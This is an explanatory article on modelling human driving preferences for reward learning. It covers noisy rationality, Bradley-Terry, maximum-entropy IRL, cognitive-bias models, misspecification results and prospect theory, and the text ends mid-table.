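# Modelling Human Driving Preferences with Bounded-Rationality and Bias Models of Choice

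## How does preference learning usually model a driver's choices?

Preference learning for driving is the attempt to infer what a driver or passenger wants from their choices. The evidence can be a recording of the person driving or their answers about which of two drives was better. Engineers use this evidence to build a reward function, a numerical score that ranks ways of driving by how well they match what the person wants. When the evidence is behaviour, the method is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a known reward.

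A driver who brakes late may enjoy speed or may have looked up late, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the driver's preferences. To infer them, an engineer needs a choice model, which gives the probability that a person with given preferences will pick each option. Most work in the field starts from the same model, called noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually pick the best option but sometimes make mistakes, with bad mistakes much rarer than small ones. The second name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same form.

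### Trajectories, features and rewards

The options in such a model are trajectories: possible paths of a vehicle over a few seconds, with their speeds and accelerations. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set the problem up in the standard way. A handful of features, each a measured property of the trajectory, describe it, and the reward is their weighted sum:

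R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and w is the list of weights. Learning what a driver wants then means learning w.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a slow lorry and can either overtake or stay behind. The features that matter are speed, distance to the next car, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch. With invented weights, each option's weighted sum of these features might be:

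| Feature | Weight | Overtake | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | +0.2 per m/s | 25 m/s: +5.0 | 15 m/s: +3.0 |
| Smallest distance to the next car | +0.05 per m | 10 m: +0.5 | 20 m: +1.0 |
| Peak jerk | −1 per m/s³ | 2.5 m/s³: −2.5 | 2.0 m/s³: −2.0 |
| Reward | | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Overtaking scores one point higher. The weights also set the trade-off between distance and speed, so this driver would give up four metres of distance to go one metre per second faster.

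Designers choose the features for each working system. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a ride by its speed, its acceleration comfort and a running prediction of the passenger's motion sickness, with three learned weights that sum to one. Collision risk has a fixed weight outside the learned part, so passenger feedback cannot lower it. The paper also tests the limits of the weighted sum. One of its three simulated passengers has a mood that drops sharply when motion sickness crosses a threshold, which a smooth score can only approximate. Across nine combinations of passenger and susceptibility to sickness, learning improved the average mood in seven, and the weak point was the threshold. Because every passenger was simulated with a formula, the results test the method but leave open how well a weighted sum describes people.

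### Two kinds of evidence, three uses

A demonstration is a record of a person driving, and demonstrations can be collected in bulk. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues gathered GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. A comparison is a person's answer to which of two trajectories is better. Each answer carries very little information, but people can judge manoeuvres that they could not easily perform. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017), by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, gives aggressive driving as a case where demonstrations are hard to get. Bıyık and Sadigh note that people's stated preferences tend to differ from what they demonstrate, so a car that copies its owner's driving may not give the ride its owner would choose as a passenger.

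Engineers use the learned preferences in three ways. The first is to predict what other drivers will do. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes a system that infers how surrounding drivers trade off safety, efficiency and comfort, then uses those trade-offs to forecast their paths. The second is to drive passengers the way they prefer, as Mo and colleagues try to do. The third is to simulate realistic traffic for testing automated cars. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) criticize popular simulators for moving the other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recordings, which misses much of the variety among real drivers. *HAD-Gen* (2025) addresses this problem by fitting rewards to recorded human driving and generating traffic from them.

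These uses put different demands on the choice model. A forecast or simulation has to predict behaviour correctly, including mistakes, but it can still work if the model is wrong about what the driver wanted. A car that serves a passenger has to get those preferences right and should not copy the mistakes.

### The formula and where it comes from

Noisy rationality gives option a the probability

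P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)),

where the sum runs over every available option b, a itself included. If the outcome of an option is uncertain, R is its expected reward. The number β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best option, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2023).

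Suppose the driver behind the lorry gets a reward of 3 for overtaking and 2 for not overtaking. At β = 1, the probability of overtaking is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. At β = 3, it is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁶), or 95%. For a given β, only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same probability. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by e^β. Serious errors are therefore very rare in this model. At β = 1, a driver with two options chooses one that is five points worse about once in 150 occasions. Real driving lapses may not become rarer in this way as the stakes rise.

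One of the formula's two roots in the psychology of choice is an axiom proposed by R. Duncan Luce in 1959. It implies that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that, if the axiom holds, each option has a positive value v, and the probability of choosing it is its v divided by the sum of the v's of all the options on offer. Setting v = exp(βR) gives noisy rationality.

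The other, older root dates to the 1920s, when L. L. Thurstone modelled each option as having a fixed value plus a random disturbance, with the person choosing whichever option comes out highest at that moment. Economists call this a random-utility model. Thurstone drew the disturbances from a normal distribution. If they instead come from the double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities obey Luce's axiom exactly. Yellott proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) that no other distribution does this once people choose among three options as well as two. Daniel McFadden, who made the idea a practical tool in economics under the name multinomial logit, credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce in an account for Access Magazine.

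In the random-utility version, the noise can represent the chooser's own inconsistency, the modeller's incomplete information about the chooser, or both. Betancourt (2026) lists both sources in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, and the same probabilities can cover them. A low β may therefore mean that the driver is careless, or equally that the engineer had no feature for exits and a careful driver stayed behind the lorry because the exit was coming up.

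### One formula for both kinds of evidence

For a comparison there are only two options, and the formula shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the choice probability depends only on the differences between the two trajectories' features, so we can fit the model with ordinary logistic regression on those differences. Using the logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal curve hardly matters here, since Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits.

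A demonstration is a choice from a much longer list, namely every trajectory the car could have followed. The standard treatment is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and Ziebart and colleagues reached it from a different starting point, the problem that behaviour underdetermines reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts the number of reward functions that could explain an expert's behaviour at infinity. A reward of zero everywhere, for one, makes any driving optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore asked for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions pass that test. From them they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. It has the form

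P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible paths. This is noisy rationality again, with β folded into the weights.

They tested the method on the taxi data, where each choice was a whole route through a network of more than 300,000 road segments rather than a few seconds of steering. The model described each route with 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the route the fitted model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route gave 72.4%. The best rival reward-learning method reached 77.7%, so most of the improvement came from learning drivers' preferences and only a little from this particular method.

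### Fitting the weights

Engineers usually find the weights by maximum likelihood: they look for the w under which the observed choices would have been most probable. For a set of demonstrations, the quantity to maximise is

L(w) = Σ [w·φ(ξᵢ) − log Z(w)],

summed over the demonstrations ξᵢ. Its slope has a simple meaning. For each weight, it is the feature total in the demonstrations minus the total that the current weights would lead one to expect.

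In the lorry example, with the weights in the table and β = 1, the model gives overtaking a probability of 73%. If the driver overtakes, the slope is the remaining 27% times the difference in features between overtaking and staying behind, which is +2.7 for speed, −2.7 for distance and +0.13 for jerk. A small step in this direction raises the weight on speed, lowers the weight on distance and makes the penalty on jerk slightly milder. The step would have been tiny if the model had given overtaking a probability of 99%. Over many demonstrations, the slopes cancel out when the expected and observed features agree.

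Much of the model's appeal is that it is easy to fit. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the fitting problem is convex whenever the reward is linear in its parameters, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best fit. Ziebart and colleagues claim this only for problems where the outcome of each action is certain. The model also has few parameters to learn, three in the lorry example and 22 for the taxis, and each has a meaning an engineer can check. The same formula covers other signals, such as a passenger correcting the car or pressing the stop button, so one fit can combine them all.

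Z(w) is hard to compute because it sums over every trajectory a car might follow, and nobody can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues summed over a smaller class of reasonably good routes, and the method in *HAD-Gen* compares each recorded trajectory with a set of generated ones from the same starting point. When a person chooses between two trajectories, the sum has only two terms, but the data are limited by how many comparisons the person is willing to answer. Bıyık and Sadigh, like Mo and colleagues, therefore keep a probability distribution over the weights and pick the pairs whose answers are most uncertain under that distribution.

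No amount of such data can separate the rationality coefficient from the scale of the reward, because the two enter the formula only as the product βR. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that, in choice models generally, data identify only the products of the scale and the weights, so modellers usually set the scale to 1. The data still determine the ratios between weights, including the four metres of distance per metre per second, but they cannot distinguish a driver who cares intensely but chooses imprecisely from one who cares mildly but chooses precisely.

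Fixing the size of the weights does not solve this problem, though it can hide it. Mo and colleagues make their weights sum to one and leave β out of the formula, so the noise in the modelled passenger's choices depends on the units used to add up costs over a 60-second ride. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate β first, by giving people a known reward to pursue and measuring how well they do. In simulations, five responses to each of four known rewards were enough to make later inference nearly as good as it would have been with the true β. They also found that guessing β too high does more harm than guessing too low, because an engineer who overestimates β mistakes the driver's errors for preferences.

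### The trouble with near-copies

Under Luce's axiom, listing nearly identical options separately makes a driver implausibly more likely to choose one of them. Suppose that overtaking the lorry and staying behind have equal rewards, so each has a probability of 50%. If we add a second way of overtaking, ten centimetres further to the left and with the same reward, each of the three options has a probability of one third. The predicted chance that the driver overtakes rises to 67%, even though the new option is almost the same manoeuvre. Betancourt gives the classic example, in which a bus company paints a second bus red and the model predicts that fewer commuters will drive.

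Duplicating options does not change the total probability of each kind of option if all are duplicated equally. Yellott imagines a choice of coffee, tea or milk, and then the same choice with the same number of identical cups of each. The formula gives coffee the same total probability both times. In driving, some manoeuvres have many more near-duplicates than others. There may be a thousand slightly different ways to pass a lorry on an open road and only a few ways through a narrow gap. The count also depends on which trajectories the engineer sampled for Z(w).

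Ziebart and colleagues considered the same property an advantage. They compared their model with one in which drivers choose noisily at each junction. Given three equally good routes, the junction-based model can assign 50% to the route that branches off early and 25% to each of the two that separate later, while theirs assigns a third to each. They objected that the junction-based model's probabilities can change for the return trip, which is hard to defend. But if the two routes that separate later are nearly identical, 50-25-25 seems like the better prediction.

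Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, offer a repair that works on whole trajectories. Their model, LESS, divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ).

D(ξ) is the sum of the similarities between ξ and every available trajectory, including ξ itself. Similarity is highest when two trajectories have identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. The width of the curve is set automatically from the sampled trajectories. In the lorry example, the two ways of overtaking each have a D of about 2, and staying behind has a D of 1. The probabilities become 25%, 25% and 50%, so the two ways of overtaking together have the same probability that overtaking had before.

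To see whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to pick a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw two equally short routes, one to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% went left. (A third route, straight through the obstacle, was an attention check.) The other group saw the same picture with two more routes on the right. Based on the first group's answers, noisy rationality predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%.

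The result is stronger evidence against the standard formula than for LESS. In the second group of 37 people, the gap between 41% and 23% is statistically significant and the gap between 41% and 47.5% is not. However, a modest bias towards the crowded side could easily go undetected in a sample that small. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicts. Choosing a line on a grid is also very different from steering through traffic.

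In reward learning, crowding among similar options distorts how much each demonstration counts. The standard formula learns too little from a driver's action that has many near-equivalents, because it spreads the credit over all of them, and too much from one that has few. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model recovered the true reward better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so LESS helps to the extent that people do lump similar options together. They also had 12 people guide a robot arm. With small samples of alternative trajectories, LESS gave steadier conclusions from a single demonstration, but in one task the standard formula was steadier when they pooled demonstrations and used the smallest sample.

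### Limits on thinking and specific biases

LESS changes how options compete but keeps the same assumption about the chooser. In both models, the person calculates the correct reward for every trajectory on the list, then makes random errors when choosing. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, had already objected to this kind of assumption in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He proposed replacing the all-knowing agent of economic theory with one whose rationality fits the information and computing power that people actually have. This is called bounded rationality, which means choosing under limits on time, information, attention or computation. For example, a driver joining a motorway has perhaps two seconds to decide, can look in only one direction at a time, and has no list of trajectories to compare.

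A limit of this kind differs from a specific bias. A driver who looks only three seconds ahead would choose better with more time or a better view, whereas one who feels a lost minute more keenly than a gained one may keep doing so however much time they have. The two can overlap, because a limit can skew choices in the same direction every time. Someone who plans three seconds ahead will tend to brake late at every red light, which is also a systematic bias.

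A model of either departure can keep the exponential formula and change the quantity inside it. Ghosal and colleagues simulate short-sighted people who discount later rewards and choose noisily according to the discounted values. If an engineer fits plain noisy rationality to such a driver, the model is misspecified, and the short sight will show up as either a lower β or weights that the driver does not hold.

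## What goes wrong when a systematic bias is treated as random error?

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, as long as they are less common than the right choice. With two options, the probability of choosing the worse one is one half when β is zero and lower at any higher β, so no non-negative β fits a person who chooses the worse option most of the time. With more than two options, the best one still has the highest probability at any β above zero.

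A systematic bias can easily push people past this limit. Suppose a driver who plans only three seconds ahead approaches 100 red lights and brakes late at 80 of them, even though they hate the lurch and would be happier braking early. If the engineer already knows the driver's reward, the best fit is β = 0, which treats each choice as a coin toss and predicts 50 late stops. If the engineer is trying to learn the reward, as is usual, the model can fit the data perfectly, but only by assigning late braking a higher reward than early braking. At β = 1, the difference has to be ln 4, or about 1.4 points, so the fitted weights will overstate the driver's taste for speed or understate their dislike of jerk.

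More data doesn't help, because systematic errors don't cancel out over many red lights as random errors would. Observing a thousand red lights would only make the engineer surer of the wrong weights. Those weights also affect other decisions, because the car uses the same weights everywhere. An inflated weight on speed makes overtaking the lorry look better too, although the driver's bias at red lights has nothing to do with lorries.

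*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a general version of this argument for decisions that unfold over many steps, assuming unlimited data and a person who takes every action at least occasionally. Under those conditions, noisy rationality is guaranteed to lead to a reward that ranks the right behaviour highest if and only if the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. If the reward must also rank the inferior ways of driving correctly, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong β, which only rescales the reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does harm, but they used a small number of answers, where one mistake can still sway the result.

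The same problem affects comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when people's answers do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it anyway gives the closest choice probabilities the model can produce, with more weight on the pairs that came up more often. Two engineers who show the same passengers different pairs of rides could therefore learn different rewards.

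A preference model can fit the data perfectly even when passengers' choices are systematically biased. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if passengers prefer ride A to ride B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Passengers who judged every ride by its last ten seconds could meet this requirement exactly, and the engineer would learn a reward that reflects only how rides end.

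One recent response is to keep the formula and vary β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which language models are trained on people's comparisons. It adjusts β according to how trustworthy each answer is. An answer with a low β has less influence on the weights, and one with β = 0 has none. This should help when only some answers are biased and the engineer can tell which. It cannot correct a biased majority, because a non-negative β can remove an answer's influence but not reverse it.

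### Biases as changes to one equation

To correct for a bias, an engineer has to write it down as a choice model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, do this for a whole family of biases by starting from the Bellman equation, the standard description of perfect planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and s′ is a situation that might come next. The value V(s) is the most reward a person can expect from s onward. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward r to γ times the value of the next situation, and averages this total over the possible next situations using the transition probabilities P. V(s) is the highest of these averages. The discount γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because V appears on both sides, a computer starts with a guess and applies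 the equation repeatedly until the values settle, with each round accounting for one more future step.

Each bias changes one part of this calculation:

| Part of the equation | Bias | Change | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Random error | Choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value) | Usually takes the quicker lane, sometimes the slower one |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n, then rescale | Takes a wet bend as if the car could not skid |
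| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale | Pulls out, sure that the oncoming car will slow down |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Count a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c·log(1 + r) | Refuses a detour that will probably save ten minutes but might cost five |
| Sum of present and future | Attention to the peak | Count the best moment instead of the total | Picks a road for one thrilling bend and ignores the queues |
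| Discount | Short sight | Lower γ, or stop after h rounds | Speeds up towards a red light |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + γV with (r + V)/(1 + kV) | Plans to stop for a rest, then drives past every service area |

The numbers n, ω, c, h and k set the strength of each bias. If a bend carries a 10% risk of a skid, a driver with n = 2 acts as if the risk were about 1%, and one with n = 0.5 acts as if it were 25%. A driver with a discount of 0.5 per second gives a penalty five seconds away 3% of its proper weight. The loss-aversion rule simplifies part of prospect theory, which needs a fuller treatment.

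Only the change to the maximum makes behaviour random. Under any of the other changes, the simulated person always does the same thing in the same situation, even when it is a mistake.

### Worse than making no inference

Chan and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated people because researchers can't give a volunteer a particular bias, and they don't know a volunteer's true reward well enough to check the scheme's answer against it.

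They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Every action led to one of two possible next situations. Leaving any of three situations earned a reward, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and a learner used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of the 64.

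The score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the final probability the learner gives the true reward, so lower is better. A learner who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 rewards as equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16. A learner who is confidently wrong can do worse. For example, one who gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

Learners who treated biased people as noisily rational did very badly, sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. Using the wrong choice model mattered far more than which bias the person had. For example, in a second test, a simulated person in a small gridworld walks across ice towards one of two rewards. A short-sighted person heads for the nearer one because the further one is beyond their planning horizon. A learner who assumes noisy rationality supposes that the person considered both, and concludes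 that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other.

The damage was probably large partly because the researchers fixed the learner's β at 10. That value implies that serious mistakes are rare, so the learner drew strong conclusions from each one. A learner that could lower β would have drawn weaker conclusions, and none at β = 0. That would have limited the harm but also discarded the evidence.

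In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short sight, a low discount factor and a fixed horizon, did less harm than ignoring short sight. This is encouraging for driving, because an engineer may have good reason to think that a driver looks only a few seconds ahead without knowing how many.

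### When a bias makes preferences easier to learn

Chan and colleagues also compared biased people with perfectly rational ones when the learner had the correct model of each. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational person, although the researchers had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. The best results came from strong optimism (ω = 3.16), followed by n = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control rule and random error with β = 10. Setting n = 0.1 produces the opposite of an illusion of control, since the person sees outcomes as close to random. Many other settings made inference harder, and a modeller can't choose how strong a real driver's bias is.

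Mistakes can help an engineer infer how strongly a driver prefers one option to another. Suppose a driver has two options, one worth θ points and the other worth nothing, with θ above zero. A perfectly rational driver always takes the first option, so their choices are the same whether θ is 1 or 10. A noisy driver with β = 0.5 takes it 62% of the time if θ is 1 and 99% of the time if θ is 10, so the engineer can estimate θ from the rate of mistakes. This requires knowing β, because choices alone determine only the product βθ.

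Short-sighted planning can help in a different way, by making drivers with different preferences act differently. In the third test, a driver on a simulated road wanted to move into the right-hand lane, which held two slower cars, while keeping to a preferred speed. The weight on keeping to that speed was 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, carried out the first action and then planned again. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned.

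With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. With three or five steps, a driver who cared enough about speed tried to get past the front car by going off the road, and one who cared less merged as before. The short-sighted driver's manoeuvre therefore depends on how much they care about speed, and the longer-sighted driver's does not. With four equally likely weights, a learner who makes no inference scores ln 4, or 1.386:

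| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The information gained is almost exactly what the choice of manoeuvre alone would provide. If two of the four weights lead the driver off the road, seeing the manoeuvre halves the possibilities, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the gain is 0.562. The last column comes from a separate method that searches for the best-fitting weights. A value of 1 means the inferred weights are in exactly the right proportions.

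These results show that short-sighted planning can be informative, but not that it usually is in real traffic. Simulation steps lasted a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon planned only 0.7 seconds ahead. The simulated drivers made no random errors, so Chan and colleagues had to invent a noise model before the learner could apply Bayes' rule. They also started the search for the best-fitting weights from the true weights, which an engineer would not know.

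Knowing the horizon matters a great deal here, because an engineer who assumed seven steps would expect a merge at all four weights, and none of those weights would explain why the driver had left the road. Chan and colleagues confirmed that assuming noisy rationality greatly harms inference in the driving task too. They accept that an approximate model of a bias is enough to beat noisy rationality, but that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model. Whether an engineer could infer the bias from driving data is a separate problem.

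### How accurate does the choice model have to be?

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice can be completely right, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A model that accounts for short-sighted planning will still leave something out. It therefore matters whether a small error in the choice model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

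Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers that seem to conflict. They measure error in the choice model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as the model predicts the person's actions less well. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

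When actions are continuous, such as how far a driver presses the accelerator, a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This has been proved for any assumed choice model, any recorded set of actions and any divergence above zero, however small. There is always a possible person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the model in every situation and for whom the recorded actions were the most likely ones, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

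The proof constructs this person to fit the recording. Suppose a driver likes gentle acceleration and behaves almost exactly as noisy rationality predicts, except for an attraction to a few pedal positions close to the floor. The range of these positions is so narrow that the attraction barely affects the driver's overall behaviour. But if the recording happens to show the pedal in that range, the engineer will conclude that the driver likes to accelerate hard.

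The good news is a theorem with an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward weights. The curve has to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. It can then have only one peak, so an action that has become less likely as a weight rises cannot become more likely again as the weight rises further. When this holds for both the person and the assumed model,

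average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The left-hand average is over the recordings the person might produce, and the right-hand average is over the situations they actually get into. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error by about 30%.

The theorems are compatible because they are about different people and different recordings. The driver with the strange attraction breaks the condition, since the probability of that one pedal position jumps at a particular set of weights. The recording is also very unlikely. The driver is more likely to choose that position than any other single position, but the range is so narrow that it contains very little of the total probability, and most recordings would miss it. The bad-news theorem allows for the worst recording, while the good-news theorem averages over all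 recordings.

Ordinary preferences can break the condition too. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which going up is best when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Similarly, a motorway driver who barely cares about speed might keep to the inside lane because it is relaxing, one who cares moderately might move out to pass the lorries, and one who cares a lot might move back in to take an exit to a faster road.

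Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. Under noisy rationality with two options and one unknown weight, the bend equals p(1 − p) times the squared difference in the feature, where p is the probability of either choice. At a probability of 99%, the bend is about a twentieth of its value at 73%, so the limit on the error is about twenty times looser if some candidate weight makes one option 99% likely.

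Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits for particular biases. If the person misjudges the transition probabilities, the divergence is at most 2AR/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in those probabilities, where A is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, as in their gridworld tests, that multiplier is 75,000. The limit shrinks to zero as the error does, but it is too loose for an engineer to offer passengers any practical guarantee.

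The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three gridworlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 points and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. Some underestimated that chance, and others discounted the future too heavily. The learner assumed they were noisily rational and inferred how much the goal was worth. As the biases grew stronger, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence, without sudden jumps.

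The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained a program to imitate their play. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitation into a model of near-perfect play, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

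That test with real people is the best evidence that improving a choice model helps, but it was an easy test, because mixing in the imitation moves the model straight towards the behaviour it is supposed to predict. An engineer who corrects for short-sightedness but leaves out loss aversion may not approach that behaviour as steadily. Each test also had only one unknown number, whereas a driver's reward has several weights, and an error in one can hide an error in another.

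People who are still learning, such as new drivers or passengers getting used to an automated car, raise a further difficulty because the way they choose changes as the data come in. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such people. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, copying the learner's latest choice is enough to find good actions, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner prefers one option to another. If the learner instead chooses noisily, with a known β and estimates that settle on the true rewards, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the learner chooses each option. As in the example with θ, the observer can infer the strength of the preference because the learner keeps making mistakes.

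### Rewards that the same behaviour cannot separate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic than Hong and colleagues. They first object to measuring error by the distance between weights. Doubling every weight can make this distance large without changing which drives the person prefers, and two sets of tiny weights with opposite signs are close together even though they rank drives in opposite orders. They instead compare how two rewards rank whole ways of behaving, using a measure that is 0 when the rankings match and 1 when they are reversed.

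By this measure, a tiny error in the discount can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a driver can reach an exit directly or by way of the middle lane. Reward A is what the driver wants. Reward B adds 95 points to A for entering the middle lane and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. To a driver with a discount of 0.95, the later penalty counts as 95 points now, so the changes cancel out and the driver behaves identically under A and B. At a discount of 0.9, the penalty counts as only 90, so B makes the middle lane 5 points more attractive than A does. An engineer who wrongly assumes 0.9 will infer the same reward from the same behaviour, whether the driver has A or B, and that reward cannot be close to both if they lead to very different rankings. Bringing the two discounts closer together doesn't remove the problem, because a larger bonus and penalty can make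 up the difference.

Mistaken beliefs about the outcomes of actions cause the same problem. Two reward functions can be indistinguishable on a slippery surface, where each steering movement has several possible outcomes, but favour opposite directions on a dry one.

This result differs from that of Hong and colleagues, whose limit for short-sighted people shrinks to zero along with the error in the discount, because they assume that only one reward fits the data. Here, A and B fit equally well. Skalse and Abate's results are also about the worst case, so a single problematic pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if most rewards cause no problem.

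How much this matters for driving depends on which rewards the engineer allows. A weighted sum of speed, distance and jerk has no term that could reward a driver for entering the middle lane and penalise them for leaving it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may rule out such cases, provided the true reward is still allowed. The cases remain possible with a neural network that can assign any reward to any movement. A short list of features rules them out, but it also excludes the true reward if the driver cares about something missing from the list, such as reaching an exit.

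## How do drivers weigh gains, losses and small chances of a crash?

When an outcome is uncertain, noisy rationality assumes that the driver multiplies each possible reward by its true probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, instead holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses rather than as final results, and that they give unlikely outcomes more weight than the probabilities justify. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman revised it into cumulative prospect theory, which most of the driver models below use.

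### How the theory values a gamble

The calculation starts from a reference point, the outcome a person treats as neutral. For a driver, this might be the expected arrival time, so arriving five minutes early is a gain and arriving five minutes late is a loss. No formal theory explains how people settle on a reference point, so the modeller has to choose it.

A value function then turns each gain or loss x into a felt value:

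v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses.

When the exponents α and η are below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The number λ measures loss aversion. If it is 2, losing $10 hurts twice as much as losing $10 would with no loss aversion. (Most papers write β for η, but β is already the rationality coefficient.)

Next, a weighting function replaces each probability p:

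w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

This is the version for gains, and the version for losses has δ in place of γ. An exponent of 1 leaves probabilities unchanged. At the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated, small probabilities go up and large ones come down:

| True probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a loss | 4.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 45.4% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
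| Weight for a gain | 5.5% | 13.2% | 18.6% | 42.1% | 79.3% | 91.2% |

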